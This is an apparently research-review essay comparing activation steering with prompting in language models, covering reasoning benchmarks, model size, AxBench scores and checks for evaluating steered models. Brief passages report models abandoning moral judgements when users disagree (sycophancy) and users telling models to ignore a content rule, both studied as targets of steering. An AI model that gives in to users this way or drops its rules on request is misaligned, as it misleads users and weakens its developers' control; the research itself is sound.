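Feature steering raised GSM8K accuracy by up to 66 points over the unsteered model, while cache steering raised it by only 0.1 points on average. This doesn't mean that features are a far more powerful place to intervene. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, and their results (in percent) show where the difference comes from:

| Condition | Feature-steering study | Cache-steering study |
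|---|---|---|
| Neither steering nor a request for steps | 24.5 | 76.3 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 79.3 | 77.6 |
| Steering | 73.3 | 75.8 |

The baseline prompt used by He and colleagues forbade explanation, and the unsteered models wrote an average of 5 to 32 tokens per GSM8K problem. Belitsky and colleagues left their baseline models free to explain, and these averaged 65 to 174 tokens, depending on the benchmark. Almost any method that makes a model write out its steps will gain a lot over the first baseline and little over the second. The chain-of-thought prompt itself gained 55 points over the first and about one over the second.

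Feature steering brought Llama-3.1-8B to 73.3%, about 3 points below the model's score in the other study when the prompt didn't forbid reasoning. That gap means little because the two studies used different prompts. Most of the 49-point gain from steering came from undoing the effect of an instruction not to reason, which the user could have deleted instead.

When the prompt's own gain is large, the share of it that steering achieves is more informative than the raw gain:

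$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{direct}}{\text{chain-of-thought prompt} - \text{direct}}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio is 48.8/54.8, or 89%. Across the six models in the feature-steering study, it ranges from 71% to 102% on GSM8K. The cache-steering study has such a small denominator that the ratio would be mostly noise.

### One model family at several sizes

Testing one model family at several sizes removes some of these differences. Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each hybrid steers the base model wherever a reasoning model would have written a different token. The next table gives results on 1,000 MATH problems that overlap with neither MATH-500 nor the training data. The reasoning models in the table are those trained by reinforcement learning alone.

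| Base model | Base (%) | Steered (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Gain (points) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.8 | 39.2 | 38.5 | 10.4 | 107 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.0 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 21.3 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 77.7 | 89.0 | 10.8 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7 | 80.6 | 95.9 | 14.9 | 49 |

Steering recovers a smaller share of the gap in larger models, but the gain in points does not fall with size. The same results could therefore be used to argue either that steering works worse in larger models or that size makes no clear difference. In the distilled reasoning models, however, the share recovered rises with size, from essentially nothing at 1.5 and 8 billion parameters to between 12% and 32% at 14 and 32 billion. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models can already produce more of the behaviours that distillation teaches. The base models and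 the hybrids received the same prompts, so these results don't show whether steering works better than an improved prompt.

Other research on model size has tested steering towards concepts rather than reasoning. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They added a vector for a concept such as Paris and measured how much this raised the probability of words like "Eiffel" relative to words for a contrasting concept such as Tokyo. With the usual procedure (steering at one fixed strength and relative depth, and measuring the probability of a single token), the effect grew steadily with model size.

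The growth came from the procedure. A strength of 1 adds the whole steering vector, but in some of these models the vector was 12% as long as the hidden state and in others 27%, with no regular relation to size. The same setting was therefore a mild push in one model and a strong one in another. To make the pushes comparable, the researchers scaled the vector $d$ to length 1 and set the strength as a fraction $c$ of the hidden state's length:

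$$\tilde h = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

The researchers also chose the layer and strength for each model on some of the 24 concepts and measured the effect on the others. Steering then worked best at about 80% of the depth of all five models, and the effects from smallest to largest model were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. The estimated trend was 0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. A second analysis with half as many test sentences gave the same trend but a wider interval, from −2.87 to 4.05. These results refute the apparent trend but don't show that size makes no difference.

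Results for older model families conflict on how model size affects steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the number of steerable concepts in the Pythia models rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with little change after 2.8 billion. According to Wu, Zhao and Chen's summary, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering became less effective as models grew. A difference in units could produce either pattern.

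Larger models may tolerate strong steering better. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found that steering had the same peak effect on Llama 70B as on Llama 8B, but the larger model's text deteriorated less at high strengths. If so, the strength would need to be chosen more carefully for small models. There is also less evidence about small models. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models in such experiments have 3 to 10 billion parameters.

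### Prompts improve faster than vectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of prompting and steering. It tested how well different methods bring a given concept into a model's replies, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions. Replies to five of them were used to choose among 14 steering strengths, and replies to the other five were used to calculate the score.

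A language model gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept ($s_c$), for following the instruction ($s_i$) and for fluency ($s_f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f}.$$

A reply with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5 overall. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a vector that forces the concept into gibberish gets no credit.

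A language model wrote one prompt for each concept. The strongest steering method in the original study, ReFT-r1, learns a direction and uses it both to detect the concept and to add it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later added a method called RePS and two larger Gemma 3 models. RePS trains a steering vector on pairs of replies to the same instruction, so that the reply with the concept becomes more probable than the one without it. Where the table gives two scores, the first is for the earlier layer.

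| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.70 / 0.73 | 1.08 / 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| RePS vector | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.89 / 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.40 | | |
| Difference of means | 0.30 / 0.18 | 0.32 / 0.16 | | |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.19 / 0.14 | | |

(Prompts do not act at a particular layer. Their two scores differ because the concepts came from a different list for each layer.)

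At 2 billion parameters, the best steering vector roughly matches the prompt, but at 9 billion the prompt is clearly better. The gap appears because prompting improves a lot with model size, while ReFT-r1 at the earlier layer scores the same at both sizes. This fits the evidence that small models follow instructions poorly. If they do, steering is most likely to match or beat prompting in the smallest models, where prompting is weakest.

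The two Gemma 3 columns are less useful for judging the effect of size because they cover a newer generation of models, tested on 100 concepts instead of 500 and with replies of up to 768 tokens instead of 128. Comparing the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters isolates the effect of size better, but that is only one comparison within one model family.

The simple methods did far worse than the trained ones, and most of the reasoning experiments used simple methods. Even in the smaller model, a difference of means scored less than half as high as the prompt. The low score for sparse autoencoders partly reflects how the researchers chose the features. *Steering LLMs?* found that features selected and labelled using training data came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. But LoRA averaged 0.62, compared with 0.89 for prompting.

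AxBench scores do not carry over directly to reasoning, because a model can mention a concept such as apple trees without solving a problem. Its warning to compare steering with prompting still applies, because a method can outperform every other steering method and still do worse than a sentence added to the prompt.

### Broad traits and exact wording

How specific a request is seems to matter more than model size. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested each aim at three levels of detail. In one example, the reply had to express autonomy at the broadest level, express it by presenting decisions as the speaker's own choice at the next, and contain the word "self-authored" at the most specific.

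The experiments tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of aim: personality, sentiment and language style. The scoring follows AxBench but runs from 0 to 4. The table averages the published scores over the three models and the three kinds of aim.

| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
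| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Both vectors matched the plain prompt on broad traits. On exact wording, the difference-of-means vector had almost no effect, and the trained vector scored less than half as much as the prompt. With examples added, the prompt beat both vectors at every level. This comparison is fairer, because the vectors had also learned from examples (70 pairs of replies for each aim).

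The prompt has an advantage at the last level because it can name the required word. A vector averaged over whole replies mostly captures what the replies have in common throughout, and a single word contributes little to it.

Even on a broad trait, steering doesn't always match prompting. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered seven instruction-tuned models towards explaining things by analogy, but asking for an analogy in the prompt remained the strongest method. The models also responded very differently to stronger steering. Gemma 2 did best at a strength of 1 and collapsed beyond it, whereas Qwen 2.5 was still improving at 2, the highest strength tested.

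Simple steering vectors probably have an effect because "Work through the problem before answering" is a broad request. They may be less effective for specific requests, such as "Write at most five numbered steps and put the result in a box." The weak results of cache steering with unusual reasoning formats, such as bracketed premises followed by arrows, are consistent with this.

### What a prompt changes inside the model

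A prompt also works by changing hidden states, so researchers can measure the change and try to copy it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model write a reply under a prompt that asks for some trait. They then ran the same reply through the model twice, once after that prompt and once after the ordinary one, and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, token by token.

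In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy strongly changed the hidden states of some tokens and barely affected others. Ordinary activation steering adds the same vector to every token, including the many that the prompt would barely change. Making the vector strong enough for the few tokens that matter may therefore damage the rest of the text.

Their replacement calculates a separate strength for each token from the hidden state $h$ itself:

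$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)\,z.$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is the overall strength, and training determines $w$, $b$ and $z$. Suppose $\alpha=1$, $z=(3,0)$, $w=(0,1)$ and $b=-2$. A token with the state (1,2) is not steered, because $2-2=0$, while one with the state (1,3) gets the full vector (3,0). One way to train the formula is to make the steered states as close as possible to those the prompt produces.

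This method outperformed earlier activation steering on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on persona traits. The training data can exclude replies in which the prompt failed, so the steering may be more reliable than the prompt it imitates. To address collapsed reasoning, one could try training on the replies in which a chain-of-thought prompt did produce steps, then steering the model on every question. This requires a prompt that works at least some of the time.

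A small calculation shows how a changed token can stand in for an added prompt token, as Zhu and Zhu proved, and where the match breaks down. In a single attention head, let $a_n$ and $v_n$ be the weight (before scaling the weights to sum to one) and value of the existing token, and $a_p$ and $v_p$ those of the prompt token. To replace both, the changed token needs

$$a' = a_n + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_n v_n + a_p v_p}{a_n + a_p}.$$

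With weights of 2 and 1 and values of (1,0) and (4,3), the changed token must have a weight of 3 and a value of (2,1). But the weights depend on which token is attending. For a later token that gives both a weight of 1, the correct value would be (2.5, 1.5), but the changed token still has (2,1).

Zhu and Zhu prove that the match stays exact for a certain set of later states and that the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from that set. In behavioural tests, steering briefly at the start balanced control and general ability about as well as prompting did, and sometimes better.

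*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026), a third study, measures how complicated the change has to be. Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave models the same texts or images under two prompts, such as one asking about a text's topic and one asking about its emotion. They looked for a single rule that turns the hidden states under the first prompt into those under the second, starting with a plain shift and then trying more complicated rules. They then replaced the hidden state at one layer with the one the rule predicted and let the model continue. The language models were OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

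A plain shift, $f(x)=x+b$, is what a fixed steering vector does. It already made the model's behaviour more like its behaviour under the second prompt. But it cannot change how far apart two texts are, because

$$(x_1+b)-(x_2+b) = x_1-x_2.$$

A question about emotion has to separate happy texts from sad ones and group texts with the same emotion, whatever their topic. The rule came close to reproducing the arrangement under the second prompt only when it could also multiply the state by a full matrix, $f(x)=Mx+b$, and behaviour improved accordingly. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this rule needs nearly 17 million parameters instead of 4,096.

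A request for reasoning may be one of the easier prompts to replace with a fixed steering vector, because it requires much the same change on every question. This would explain why a fixed vector can start a chain of thought, but none of the six datasets tested such a request. Besides getting the model to start reasoning, a good prompt can also specify what to check, how much to write and where to put the answer.

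### The choice in practice

Steering requires access to the model's weights. But anyone with that access can also use a prefill or the model's reasoning switch, if it has one, and both are easier to set up. Steering makes most sense when someone can modify the model but not the instructions it receives, for instance because another team or the end user writes them. Steering with the features from He and colleagues worked even when the prompt explicitly forbade reasoning.

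Steering may also hold up better when a user tries to cancel an instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues told models to avoid certain kinds of content, then had users ask them to ignore that rule. In Gemma 3 12B, a prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 2, where higher is better, and a RePS vector scored 0.87. In Gemma 2 2B, the prompt scored 0.77 and the vector 0.81 or 0.56, depending on the layer, so the advantage is much less certain in a small model. When users didn't try to cancel the rule, prompting suppressed the content better at every model size.

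Anyone with labelled data, meaning questions with known answers, should start by comparing several prompts on a few dozen of them. The same questions can then help to choose a steering layer and strength, but the final comparison needs fresh ones. A larger set makes it possible to train the steering vector. The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning nearly matched full training on mathematics, and where they fell short, LoRA usually closed the gap. Anyone with the data and computing power for such training should therefore also consider LoRA. Computing a difference-of-means vector requires only pairs of prompts, but choosing its strength without checking any answers is risky.

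Either method can use fewer tokens. On the logical-deduction task, steered Gemma-3-12B scored 95.6% with 36 tokens per reply, while the chain-of-thought prompt scored 95.2% with 136. On GSM8K, steered Llama-3.1-8B also wrote much shorter replies than it did with the prompt, but scored 6 points lower. Cache steering made replies to multiple-choice questions longer. For shorter replies, asking for brief steps is worth trying first.

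If the reasoning has to follow a particular format, a prompt with examples is the better choice. A steering vector is a reasonable option if the goal is only to make the model reason.

Combining the two methods is worth testing mainly when the prompt alone gives disappointing results. Adding feature steering to the chain-of-thought prompt raised GSM8K accuracy by 4.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.7 in Gemma-3-4B, but by no more than 1.4 in the other four models. On logical deduction, it raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 50.0% to 80.8% but lowered Qwen3-0.6B's from 82.8% to 78.4%.

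## Checking a steered model before relying on it

Because steering can help one model and hurt another, a developer who wants to rely on it should first run six checks:

1. Measure the gain on questions that played no part in building the vector or choosing its settings. If it disappears, it came from the search.
2. Tune a prompt as carefully as the vector. If the prompt does as well, the vector is unnecessary.
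3. Try random vectors of the same length. If they also work, the direction doesn't matter.
4. Test other tasks and other wordings, which can reveal a narrow gain or a loss elsewhere.
5. Collect written answers as well as multiple-choice ones, to catch damaged text and vectors that merely favour a letter.
6. Repeat the test at several strengths, to see how close the chosen one is to a collapse.

Each check should count how many replies are correct and how many include reasoning, since a model may write out steps after it has settled on an answer.

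### Fresh questions, and enough of them

*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate problems to build, tune and test a steering vector for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The researchers computed the vector from 100 MATH training problems, chose its strength on a held-out set, and measured the final score on the 500 problems of MATH-500. They also added the same vector to two related models without recomputing it, which tests whether it depends on peculiarities of the first model.

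The final set has to be large. Suppose a model solves 60% of the questions without steering and 70% with it. If each condition uses $n$ different questions, the standard error of the 10-point gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4+0.7\times0.3}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.45}{n}},$$

which is 13.4 points for 25 questions and 3.0 points for 500. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way.

Using the same questions in both conditions gives a narrower interval. Let $b$ be the share of questions that steering turns from wrong to right, and $c$ the share it turns from right to wrong. The gain is $b-c$, and its standard error is

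$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b=0.2$ and $c=0.1$, this is 10.8 points for 25 questions and 2.4 for 500.

| Questions | 95% interval, different questions (points) | 95% interval, same questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −16 to +36 | −11 to +31 |
| 500 | +4 to +16 | +5 to +15 |

A 10-point gain on 25 questions is only two or three extra correct answers, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. If the gain is the same on 500 questions, the true effect is almost certainly positive.

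Small pilots become even more misleading when a developer uses them to search for good settings. Suppose a steering setting is useless, and on average it turns 15% of answers from wrong to right and another 15% from right to wrong. On a 25-question pilot, it still has about an 18% chance of a net gain of three or more correct answers. If the developer tries ten such settings and their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks this good is 86%. On 500 questions, the chance that a single useless setting gains at least 10 percentage points is below one in 10,000.

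This seems to have happened to haliseker, in *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, who tried to stop two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters from abandoning a moral judgement when the user disagreed. Five steering approaches had large effects in pilots with about 15 to 29 cases that collapsed at about 130 cases. The two best approaches still reduced the rate of giving in by 5 to 7 points, but this reduction was not statistically reliable. The 7-billion-parameter model gave in 31% of the time. At that rate, a comparison between two sets of 130 replies has a margin of about 11 points either way, so 130 cases were enough to rule out a very large effect but too few to confirm a reduction of 5 to 7 points.

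### A prompt with the same tuning

A developer who tries 20 combinations of layer and strength should also try about 20 prompt wordings, including one-word prefills, and choose among them using the same questions. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that a difference-of-means vector consistently made Gemma-2-2B begin its replies with "If" and solve 13.0% of GSM8K, while supplying "If" as the first word gave 16.4%. In Gemma-2-9B, the vector had much the same effect as supplying the word "First". Raising a single autoencoder feature did slightly better in the smaller model, at 18.9%, but a prompt with eight worked examples beat every steering method by a wide margin.

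Steering and prompting should be compared through to the end of the task. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering in more realistic settings, such as deciding whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline a request. With Qwen3-8B, a vector from principal component analysis scored slightly higher than prompting on the initial decision (42.0% compared with 40.5%) but lower on the follow-up (16.3% compared with 24.5%). Prompting also led every steering method on instruction following and follow-up success in all three models. Similarly, a test of steering against collapsed reasoning should check whether replies reach a correct answer, as well as whether they open with a step.

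### Random vectors of equal length

To make a random vector $r$ as long as the steering vector $v$, draw a list $\varepsilon$ of random numbers from a normal distribution and rescale it:

$$r=\lVert v\rVert\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert}.$$

The next step is to add $r$ at the same layer, tokens and strength as $v$. Any effect $r$ has comes from disturbing the model, because its direction has nothing to do with reasoning.

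*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) took a reasoning vector from a language model and added it to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also reads images. Average accuracy was 66.6% without steering, 66.4% with a random vector and 68.3% with the reasoning vector. The gain is small, but the vector's direction appears to have caused it.

*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) reported less reassuring results. It steered models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays and compared the chosen vectors with 20 random ones. The random vectors alone could shift the score by a large amount, and in several conditions the chosen vector did not clearly stand out from them. A vector can change how readily a model gives a positive answer without improving its ability to recognise the disease.

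It is also worth testing the opposite vector, $-v$, because if $v$ and $-v$ have the same effect, the direction can't explain it. On one borderline dilemma, haliseker found that the steering vector, its opposite and a random vector all made the model give in more often. Suppression tests can mislead too, since replies that stay long after a reasoning feature is suppressed may only be a sign that the model is damaged.

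Comparing the chosen vector with only one random vector is not enough. If the chosen vector is no better than a random one, it still has a 50% chance of outperforming a single random vector, but only a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of outperforming each of 20.

### Other tasks, and the exact model

A vector computed from arithmetic problems may help only with arithmetic. Cai and colleagues found that gains on problems like those used to build a vector often failed to carry over to new kinds of problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the prompt can also weaken a vector, and that a positive average can hide questions on which steering does nothing or backfires. Reporting $b$ and $c$ separately would reveal this. A gain of 10 points could mean that steering corrected 10% of the answers and spoiled none, or that it corrected 30% and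 spoiled 20%.

Steering can also produce the intended behaviour while making the rest of the reply worse. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, punctuation habits and imitations of public figures. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 100. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for a prompt, but 51.4 on public figures, compared with 89.1 for the prompt. Across all behaviours, relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. A test set should therefore include ordinary requests that need no reasoning, to check whether the steered model still answers them sensibly.

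A steering method's success in one model is weak evidence that it will work in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods try to replace worked examples in the prompt with a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and the researcher adds it to the hidden state. A task vector is a hidden state taken from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the model's own hidden state at one layer.

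The 11 tasks involved pairs of words, such as a country and its capital or an English word and its translation. For each combination of model and task, Da Silva and colleagues compared the model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy after five examples. The table shows the share of combinations in which steering recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% (%) | At least 75% (%) | At least 90% (%) | All of it (%) |
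|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

These figures are optimistic, because the researchers tried every layer and kept the best result. Even so, a tuned function vector came within 10% of the five-example accuracy in only about half of the combinations. Tests of function vectors used 50 word pairs per task, which is enough to detect the large failures the researchers were interested in, but not small differences.

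The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. The original study reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that DoLa improved the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 26% to 32%. But Llama 3 8B stayed at 32%, and Qwen2-7B fell from 39% to 37%.

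The researchers looked for an explanation in the models' designs, such as the number of layers or attention heads, and found no clear pattern. None of their tasks required a chain of thought, so the percentages do not transfer to reasoning vectors. Still, they make it risky to assume that a method for building vectors in one model family will work in another, so the developer has to test the exact model they plan to run.

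### Written answers and shuffled options

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, based on experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. These benchmarks are popular because a program can read the answer from the probability of one letter. But the model writes almost nothing, so the tester can't see whether it would have repeated itself or drifted off the subject.

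A gain on multiple-choice questions may also be unrelated to the intended behaviour. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built the steering vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Then they kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant.

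Suppose a vector is meant to push the model towards "expected", which used to be option C. If A now means expected and C means normal, a vector that encodes the meaning should favour A, and one that encodes the letter should favour C. Under all five new assignments, the average push towards the old letter was stronger than the push towards the old meaning. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length, so a vector can pass that check and still push towards a letter more than the intended meaning.

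Steering vectors can follow an answer's letter rather than its meaning, though on a set of questions about whether actions are good, acceptable or bad, they mostly followed the meaning. A developer can test which one a vector follows by shuffling the answer options and measuring the gain again. This test matters for reasoning vectors if the direct answers used to build them were single letters.

Gao and colleagues also tested published vectors for three behaviours in two Llama 2 models, using both multiple-choice answers and written replies. The vector for refusing requests had a large effect in multiple choice but no reliable effect in written replies. The vector for sycophancy showed no increase in sycophancy in multiple choice but raised it in written replies by 1.11 points on the judges' scale (95% interval 0.57 to 1.75). A multiple-choice test alone would have led to the wrong conclusion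 about both vectors.

### Several strengths

In Bas and Novak's tests, the target behaviour usually became more common as the steering strength rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, so quality had already dropped somewhat by the time the behaviour peaked. The best strength is therefore often lower than the one that produces the behaviour most often.

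Steering too strongly can also reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) tested strengths from 0 to 0.5 on Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA rose smoothly at first, then began to fall at the highest strength. The measure a developer watches, such as trace length, can keep improving after accuracy starts to fall. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) steered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model towards shorter traces. Stronger steering kept shortening them well past the point where the model began to lose many correct answers on MATH-500.

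Bas and Novak found no relationship across 50 behaviours between how well steering worked and the distance between the two sets of examples used to build the vector, even though widely separated sets might be expected to give a clearer direction. The correlation was −0.045, with a 95% interval from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes a strong link but does not rule out a weak one. The number of examples seemed to matter more, because having more of them allowed stronger steering before the text deteriorated.

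*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests shortening the search by first raising the strength until the model clearly breaks down, then searching only below that point. The model has broken down when a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the reply no longer depends on the prompt. The final test should include strengths slightly above and below the chosen one. If most of the gain disappears at a neighbouring strength, the gain was probably luck, or it will not survive a small change in the prompts.

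### Whether a direction stands for one concept

Testing several strengths matters partly because stronger steering may not always produce more of the same behaviour. Many researchers expect that it will because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. Under this hypothesis, moving further along a direction strengthens its concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts.

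Hewitt (2026) constructed a counterexample to each expectation in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The first is a single vector $v$ that makes the model perform a different task when added at each of four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. For example, adding $\alpha_1v$ might make the model write with negative sentiment. The second is a pair of vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

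A small example shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the position of the hidden state along some direction, and suppose a later layer computes

$$f(x)=\max(0,x-1)-2\max(0,x-2)+\max(0,x-3).$$

The function $f$ is zero up to $x=1$, rises to 1 at $x=2$ and is zero again from $x=3$ onwards. If $f$ triggers a behaviour, a push of 2 produces it but a push of 4 does not. A second function of the same shape, centred on 4, could trigger a different behaviour. Two vectors that each push by 2 would then together produce the second behaviour instead of a stronger version of the first. This is only an illustration, but feed-forward layers can compute such functions.

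Hewitt's results mean that a successful test at one strength does not establish what a direction represents. The label "reasoning vector" is justified only at the layer and strengths where someone has tested the vector. Developers also cannot assume that adding a reasoning vector to a brevity vector will produce brief reasoning, even if each works alone.

Another reason for caution is that steering vectors may not encode the concepts they are meant to. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used sparse autoencoders to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. If a vector encodes its concept, the matching feature should be among its largest components. It was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than Hewitt's experiments, because the autoencoders or their feature labels could be at fault.

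Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way. The experiments show that such vectors exist, but not how often a difference-of-means vector would have an unrelated effect when doubled. Hewitt answers that an average of hidden states is no more natural than a trained vector, and that trained vectors steer better. But Hewitt accepts that a precise definition of "natural" might exclude the counterexamples, and that some directions may be linear.

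Defenders of the linear view can still claim that some concepts have their own directions, and that linearity is a useful approximation over a limited range of steering strengths. The strength tests on reasoning fit this weaker claim, since accuracy changed smoothly before it fell. But defenders can no longer assume that any direction that steers well represents a single concept.
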